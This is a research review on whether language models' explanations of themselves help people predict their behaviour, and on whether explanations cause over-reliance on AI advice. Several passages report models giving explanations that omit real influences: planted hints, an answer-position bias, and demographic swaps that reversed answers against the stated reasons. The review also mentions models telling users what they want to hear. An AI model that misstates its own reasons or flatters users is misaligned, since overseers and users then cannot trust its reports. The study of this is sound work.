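This example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which proposes two measures of how well an explanation supports such predictions. To compute them, a language model first writes new questions related to the explanation. An observer then picks out the questions that the explanation implies an answer to, and these form the set *C*. For each question *x′* in *C*, *h*(*x′*) is the answer the observer expects and *g*(*x′*) is the model's actual answer.

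Simulation precision is the share of these expectations that turn out to be right:

precision = (number of questions in *C* where *h*(*x′*) = *g*(*x′*)) ÷ (number of questions in *C*)

Simulation generality is the diversity of the questions to which the explanation applies:

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two different questions in *C*)

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The new questions are whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so *C* contains the other three questions, and the observer expects a yes to each. If the model answers yes only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Penguins fly"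 and "sparrows fly" share one word out of three, as do the other pairs, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Now suppose the explanation is only that all eagles can fly, and the new questions are about golden eagles, bald eagles and sea eagles. The model answers yes to all three, so precision is 1. Any two of these questions share two words out of four, so generality falls to 1/2. A narrow explanation can easily be precise because it implies so little, so the researchers measure both.

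Observers sometimes disagree about what an explanation implies. One model's explanation was that monkeys do not outlive humans because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this showed how the model would decide whether turtles outlive sharks, while others objected that the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. The researchers therefore told annotators to count a question only if the explanation logically implied an answer, and to fill any gaps with common knowledge.

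The models tested in 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now long out of date. On yes/no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Giving the reasoning before or after the answer made no clear difference. The more lasting result is that precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation. This suggests that training models to give explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

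To check the measure, the researchers also made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. But unlike simulatability gain, it doesn't compare people's predictions with and without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so people might have done quite well by always predicting the right answer.

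### Predicting longer texts

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) tests whether people can predict what information a text will contain, because nobody can predict the exact wording of, say, a news summary. A language model splits an explanation into small units. For example, a model might explain that its summaries include the main event, the date, a quotation and the consequences. A new article is a suitable test only if it contains all four. If the model's summary of that article leaves out only the consequences, the explanation's precision is 3/4.

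Medical advice needs an extra step because an explanation contains both facts about the patient and suggestions. The facts must appear in the new patient's question, and the researchers then look for the suggestions in the model's answer. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81% to 89% of the expected units appeared in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in medical answers. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, more reliably than answers that depend on detailed knowledge. A small change to a medical question can also justify different advice, for example when a person with chest pain adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement.

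The method worked less well for medicine. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. These splitting errors probably don't explain all of the difference in precision, because the medical answers contained every expected suggestion when the model received its original explanation along with the new question.

The high score for news summaries may also owe less to the explanations than it seems. The researchers had told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, and anyone would expect a news summary to include the main event. The study had no group that predicted the summaries without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

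### How the choice of questions decides the result

The same explanation can seem helpful or useless depending on which questions researchers ask. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to an original question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The researchers created the follow-ups in seven ways and tested 100 of each kind.

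| How the follow-up differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
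| **All** | **61%** | **63%** |

When a follow-up was very similar to the original question, many participants predicted the same answer again. They were usually right, which left little room for an explanation to help (a ceiling effect). When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than guessing, and the explanation often did not address the condition that had changed. The gains in the table are too small to rank the seven kinds of follow-up reliably, but the differences in difficulty are large.

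Participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

A test question can also be too far from the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, people need to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not mention. Researchers therefore can't tell from a wrong prediction whether the explanation was faithful or whether the person understood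 it.

An explanation can also seem more informative about a model than it is because it conveys knowledge of the subject. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model predicted how other models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading the chain of thought of a small model, Llama-3-8B, improved its predictions of that model's answers by 24 percentage points, but it also improved its predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18 points. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help to predict any competent model. In the earlier notation, the predictor had learned more about *f* than about *g*. Researchers can check for this by testing whether one model's explanation also helps people predict another model.

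The way researchers change an input also affects what they can measure. If they change one feature at a time, they can't test whether people understand how features interact, which participants in the lending experiment often misjudged. But larger automatic edits may produce nonsense, such as the phrase "vibrant with devoid events" in one of Hase and Bansal's edited film reviews. The researchers still consider such inputs worth testing because a model will respond to them. Mayne and colleagues avoid nonsensical inputs by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Real records seem better for testing whether people can predict a model in ordinary use, while strange inputs seem more relevant to how it might behave under attack.

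### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often have another model make the predictions. Sun, for example, trains a second model to imitate the first and measures how much explanations improve the imitation. But explanations may help a model much more or much less than they help a person.

In Hong and Roth's yes/no study, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one, which could already predict more answers without help, by about 15. People gained only 2 points, although the comparison is not exact because the language models could decline to infer an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific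 claims that were often wrong.

The evidence on how well language models imitate human predictions is mixed. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues asked annotators to follow strict rules about what an explanation implied, and found that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But when Hong and Roth let people predict in their own way, a language model made the same yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. Language models can therefore help researchers compare many explanations cheaply, but researchers still need to test people to show that they understand more.

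### Is prediction the same as understanding?

The main objection to all these tests is that predicting a model differs from understanding it. People can predict outputs without knowing how the model produces them, as participants did when they assumed GPT-4 would give the same answer again. They can also know exactly how a model works and still predict it badly. A complete list of a neural network's weights is a perfectly faithful description of the network, as Chen and colleagues point out, but nobody could use it to work out an answer.

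In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people written rules about the food preferences of imaginary aliens and asked whether a recommended meal was consistent with them. Participants could see all the rules while answering, but took longer when the rules had more lines or introduced more new concepts. This test, which the researchers call verification, measures whether people can follow an explanation, not whether they could predict what a real model would do.

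The usual reply is that people who use or oversee a model need to predict what it will do. A loan officer has to know which decisions to check, even if they can't describe the calculation behind them. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so a safety inspector has to draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations are useful mainly for drawing such conclusions. Chen and colleagues, who defined *f*, *g* and *z*, even treat knowledge of a mechanism, such as which features matter most, as part of understanding *g*.

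This reply is convincing about people who know the mechanism but can't predict the model, because their knowledge has little practical use, but it is less convincing about people who predict well without knowing the mechanism. Someone who has learned only that a model is usually right will predict it well until an unfamiliar kind of case comes up, which is when oversight matters most. Researchers can make this shortcut less useful by testing people on unfamiliar inputs and including many of the model's errors. A high score on such a test would be much better evidence of understanding than one on ordinary questions. Even so, the food experiments suggest that people who score well may not use what they know when they have a decision to make and can simply accept the model's answer.

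## Do a model's explanations of itself help people predict what it will do?

Someone who talks with a language model about itself can learn from how it answers new questions and from its explanations of its behaviour. The explanations are useful only if they contain information about that behaviour; otherwise, follow-up questions will just produce more uninformative explanations. The value of the conversation therefore depends partly on how much a single self-explanation helps a person predict what the model will do.

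### Reasons for doubt

Models' explanations often leave out things that influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct option in every multiple-choice example came first. Models picked up this pattern and favoured the first option, but when asked to explain their answers, they generally gave reasons that did not mention it. In later experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

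*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to expect this. Asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, so the explanation may not describe the answer it would otherwise have given. Models also tend to give users the responses they want to hear.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) measure such omissions in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. For example, a model might be asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answer "to be helpful". If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.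 It would be 1 if a model mentioned exactly the insertions that changed its answers, and 0 if its mentions were unrelated to whether its answers changed.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, initially scored near 0. After Cheah and colleagues rewarded them for mentioning an insertion only when it had made a difference, the score rose to as much as 0.664. In a separate experiment, they trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this but still did not mention the insertions in their explanations. A direct question might therefore reveal an influence that a general explanation omits. This would favour dialogue, although these models needed special training before they could answer such questions.

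### Measuring the information in an explanation

An explanation that omits one influence on a model's behavior may still be informative about others. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much explanations help an observer predict what a model will do overall, using the kind of counterfactual test that Chen and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of their seven datasets consist of records, such as those of patients, employees or bank customers, and the seventh consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, explain its answer, and then judge a similar patient. Five language models predicted the second judgement, once knowing only the first answer and once with the explanation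 as well. No people took part. The measure of success is:

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanations)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without explanations, which is the most that explanations could correct. The result is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't change accuracy and negative if they lower it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalized gain was 9.55 ÷ 27.5, or about 35%.

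Dividing by the room left for improvement makes the comparison between models fairer. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while raising it from 90% to 95% removes half, though both are gains of 5 points. Without the division, a model that was already easy to predict would look worse at explaining itself. But when few errors remain, a small random change in accuracy produces a large change in the score.

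| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain | Explanations after which all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

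Explanations helped predict behavior for all 18 models, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. The smallest models' explanations helped least, but above a modest size there was no clear trend with size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, scored highest. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

Predictors probably did not make these gains just by knowing the right answers. The models averaged only about 39% to 68% correct on the six datasets that have right answers, so a predictor who always gave the right answer would often have been wrong about the model. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and estimated that the best possible score was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, far above the roughly 35% that each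 achieved.

The benefit depended heavily on the subject. The average normalized gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma 3 models had negative gains. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations.

This positive result is hard to compare with the near-zero scores that Cheah and colleagues found. Before any extra training, Qwen3 8B scored near 0 on mentioning inserted words in their test, but its explanations had a normalized gain of 29% in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. An explanation may describe the main factors in a medical judgement reasonably well and still miss the effect of a stray word. A person who wants to predict ordinary cases may care more about the main factors, while someone looking for hidden influences needs explanations that mention the stray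 word.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations met this definition, with a rate of around 7% for the leading models. The definition doesn't require that the explanation caused the errors, so the count may include questions that every predictor would have got wrong without the explanation.

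GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had to choose whether a self-driving car without brakes should hit a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve into four women crossing on a red light. Both chose the barrier. Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to "the principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm to others", and GPT-5.2 wrote that holding the current course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve, contrary to the reasons they had given.

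Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but two models from different companies reversed in the same way, which is less likely to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave another misleading explanation when it predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000. It gave her occupation as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. When the researchers changed her description to black and divorced, the model changed its prediction.

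The overall figures don't show a general pattern of models hiding prejudice behind respectable reasons, although such cases suggest one. In the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but in the breast cancer questions, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting relevant but complicated reasons into words.

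A model's stated confidence may give readers some warning of when its explanations will help less. Explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model's stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. But stated confidence was rarely low, and the smaller models did not show this difference consistently.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

An explanation might help because it reveals how the model decided, or because any sensible account of the same answer would help. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in every family, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across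 the families, explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did.

The advantage can still determine whether people predict a particular case correctly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 explained its prediction mainly by her short time there, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. The researchers then changed her description to include a postgraduate degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read its own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

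Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that is unavailable to an outsider who sees only its inputs and outputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models explained their own internal features better than other models did, including more capable ones, although they often needed training first. But explainers also did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining, so the advantage may come from similarity, which is greatest when a model explains itself.

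Other researchers therefore doubt that models observe their own thinking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than others do, but does not regard this as proof that they are aware of how they process information. It attributes the advantage to the abstractions they have learned. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's architecture gives it an advantage in explaining its own internal states, since it already works with its own representations and any other model would have to translate them. For someone who only wants to predict a model, this dispute matters less than the size of the advantage, which was small in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues.

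### Information about the model or about the question

The June 2026 paper *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* raises a similar doubt about where the benefit comes from. Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages and compared the models' explanations of themselves with feature attributions put into words. To produce the attributions, a separate program altered parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most affected a model's answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

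| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word, quoted | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Paraphrase of the influential evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

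Hong and Roth conclude that a fluent explanation isn't necessarily useful, since a plain template with a quoted sentence did far better than a smooth paraphrase. But the prompts in their paper give the predictor the two questions and the model's first answer without the passage, so the quoted sentence may have helped by supplying part of the missing text. Even a random sentence added 4.5 points for Llama 3, although the influential sentence added much more.

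The missing passage may also explain much of why the chains of thought helped. In one case, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that the model would answer 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly expected the model to give no answer. That information about the passage would help it predict any careful reader's response. This fits the finding that Llama's chains of thought also helped considerably in predicting other models.

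The ranking of explanations also varies. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama 3, chains of thought still added 17.9 points, but the quoted sentence added only 3.9. Chains of thought helped more than justifications in the June experiment, but Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3's explanations to users were more useful than its reasoning traces. Those traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, whereas the chains of thought and justifications in the June experiment were about equally short. Length and content probably matter more than whether a text counts as a chain of thought.

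Language-model predictors can also score well without using explanations much. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked such predictors how another model would classify texts. The model had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would have scored 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the category names scored above 70%, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the model.

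Explanations of very different quality could then produce the same score. In one task, the model sorted short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the dentist category with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Ph.D." and "Professor", words that counted against that category. Predictors averaged 71% with either. Poché and colleagues tested only fairly small predictors without extended reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. People may not share a language model's habits and mistakes, so they could gain more or less from the same explanation.

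### What people gain

The 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers for Hong and Roth in January 2026 were student volunteers, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models often, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction and briefly justified it.

Explanations raised their confidence far more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth do not report a normalized gain, but it can be calculated here from their accuracy figures, 0.614 without explanations and 0.634 with them:

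(0.634 − 0.614) ÷ (1 − 0.614) = 0.020 ÷ 0.386 ≈ 5%

The same calculation for average confidence, on its five-point scale, gives (4.38 − 3.21) ÷ (5 − 3.21), or about 65%. The explanations took people almost two-thirds of the way to complete confidence but removed only about a twentieth of their errors. This is close to an illusion of understanding, although the volunteers rated their ability to predict individual answers, not their grasp of the model as a whole.

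The abstract says that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people and language models alike. This overstates the result for people, because explanations did not help them with two of the seven kinds of follow-up question. The study also had no group that answered twice without explanations, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

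### When explanations helped and when they distracted

Participants' written justifications show how they used the explanations. Participants predicted best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. From the word "eligible", a participant reasoned that GPT-4 would not answer that many American students are guaranteed a lunch.

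Other explanations were relevant but unnecessary. One participant had already predicted the answer to a question about harbor seals at the Smithsonian's National Zoo, and the explanation only confirmed that the zoo had none, so it could make the participant more confident but not more accurate.

People struggled when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. An example from the study's instructions shows why. GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because their shape and weight are different and the game would probably damage them. The follow-up question asked whether they could if they were altered to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The change removes the first reason but not the second, and the explanation doesn't show whether the risk of damage alone would be enough for a "no", though a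 person could ask about that in a conversation.

Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation with a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer to the new question, such as the comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. More explanation in a conversation might make this worse, since every reply adds details that a person could mistake for the deciding one.

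### Why language models may gain more than people

Explanations raised the scores of Hong and Roth's two language-model judges by about 30 and 15 points, compared with 2 for people. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to predict, which counted as an error, while people always had to guess. Explanations made the judges decline less often, which raised their scores even when their predictions were no better.

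In one set of results, the way declined questions were scored accounts for roughly half of the gain. When the stronger judge read GPT-4's chains of thought, its overall accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers to questions written by GPT-3.5 rose from 49% to 69%. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 59% to 80%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 83% to 87%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 79%. That 10-point gain is still well above what people gained.

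People and language models may also make different errors before they see an explanation. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer to a similar question, a strategy the instructions suggested. People who already expect the same answer have less need of an explanation to keep them from wrongly predicting a change.

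But expecting the same answer can also be a mistake, and explanations should correct it. Hong and Roth's language-model judges often predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer, even when that was wrong. Explanations reduced this tendency by 20 to 30 points on follow-up questions written by language models. People's accuracy on the same kinds of question barely changed, so they apparently did not benefit in the same way.

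More capable predictors generally gain less from explanations because they need less help. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations added about 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors but only about 5 for the two stronger ones. The difference is smaller after normalizing, with gains of about 33% to 36% for the weaker predictors and 23% to 24% for the stronger ones. But a lack of room to improve can't explain why people gained so little, since they started at 61%.

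The judge models were also poor substitutes for people. The weaker one agreed with people about 60% of the time. The stronger one agreed only about 57% of the time when Hong and Roth's results are averaged across the seven kinds of question, so the more capable model's predictions were no closer to people's.

The 5% gain for people and the 11% to 37% gain for language models come from studies that also used different questions and models, so the difference does not measure how much worse people are at using explanations. Mayne and colleagues asked about records with a fixed set of features, and told each model to discuss how these had influenced its decision and list the most important ones. Hong and Roth asked general-knowledge questions, where an explanation may include little about the facts needed for the next question. They also used GPT-4, which is much older than most of the models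 Mayne and colleagues used.

The human sample is too small to establish how much people gain. With 100 predictions for each kind of question, a 2-point improvement is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If we treat the predictions as independent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain, or a normalized gain between about −8% and 18%. The upper part of that range overlaps with the lowest scores Mayne and colleagues found. The uncertainty may be greater because all the questions came from only 50 originals and the volunteers were students with an interest in AI.

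## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

After reading GPT-4's explanations, Hong and Roth's volunteers were much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Misplaced confidence does more harm when people have to decide whether to use a model's answer. In many experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right, even though a bad reason should help them notice a bad answer. The exceptions suggest what an explanation needs to contain.

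### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The simplest way to measure them is to show people the model's answers and record how often they agree. But agreement is not always reliance, because a person might have given the same answer without the model. For example, a model may recommend approving an applicant who later defaults, but the loan officer would have approved the loan anyway.

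A two-stage design avoids this problem. People first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. Schemmer and colleagues defined two measures for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out case by case. Relative positive AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right:

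relative positive AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice) ÷ (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

Relative positive self-reliance is how often people keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong:

relative positive self-reliance = (right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice) ÷ (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

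Suppose the loan officer decides on ten applications in this way.

| Officer's first decision | Model's advice | Cases | Officer's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | Keeps all three |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Switches in three, keeps one |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | Keeps one, switches in one |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps it |

The officer's AI reliance is 3/4 and self-reliance is 1/2. The officer was right five times alone and seven times with advice. If explanations persuaded the officer to follow the model every time, AI reliance would rise to 1 and self-reliance would fall to 0, but the officer would still be right seven times. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether people judge advice or just copy it.

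Only two of the ten cases count towards self-reliance, and a more accurate model would leave even fewer, so researchers need many cases to measure it well. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same measures and counts only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, because the others don't clearly show reliance.

Explanations can affect AI reliance and self-reliance differently. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected AI reliance but had no significant effect on self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher AI reliance than explanations that only listed features, but to lower self-reliance than no explanation.

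Most of the experiments below show people the AI's answer straight away, so they measure only how people respond to right and wrong advice. An explanation that makes people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones has helped them tell the two apart, while one that makes them accept more of both has mainly persuaded them.

### Persuasion that looked like help

Several early experiments suggested that explanations improve people's decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such experiments and found that the AI had nearly always been much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will raise their scores.

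Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and, for the LSAT questions, short arguments by experts.

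On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but showing explanations along with the AI's confidence did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with highlights explaining the AI's chosen answer. On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

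For book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, and they received feedback after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing the AI make obvious mistakes, people became less willing to follow it.

### The cost of checking

Accepting wrong advice can be a sensible way to save effort rather than carelessness. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. People can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer unchecked. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking considerably easier.

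A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Suppose that checking always reveals an error and the right answer. If *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *c* the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *b* > *c*

If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking is worth 10 cents of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it earns 1 cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes, *c*. But highlighting words in a beer review hardly reduces that effort, because a careful reader still has to read the review.

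Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but not detectably in small and medium-sized ones. Solving such a large maze alone takes a long time, but following a coloured line is fairly easy. When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it onto the maze themselves, and they relied on wrong advice about as much as they did with no explanation.

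In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze.

These results support the account, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that highlights would help in medium-sized mazes, and that prediction failed. The account can also explain almost any result if researchers estimate the effort of checking only after they know what people did. The last experiment partly addressed this problem by measuring how much people valued the explanations. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

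The mazes were also an unusually favourable test of explanations, because every wrong answer came with a path that broke a visible rule. But a language model can give a wrong answer a fluent justification that has no obvious flaw.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how this affects people who can't easily tell whether an answer is right. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose only questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly.

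Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer appeared either on its own or with an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
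| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones even without an explanation, probably because the researchers had chosen questions with misleading wrong answers. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. But when people saw an explanation as well as the sources, most of that reduction disappeared.

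Whether an explanation is worth including depends partly on how accurate the model is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have answered about 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. An explanation can therefore improve average results while making people worse at catching errors.

People opened sources in about a quarter of the tasks that included them, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The sources were generally accurate, but people chose whether to open them, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

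Explanations also made people less curious. When people saw a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation. This is a problem for conversational explanation because a person who is satisfied with a wrong answer has no reason to ask the question that might expose it.

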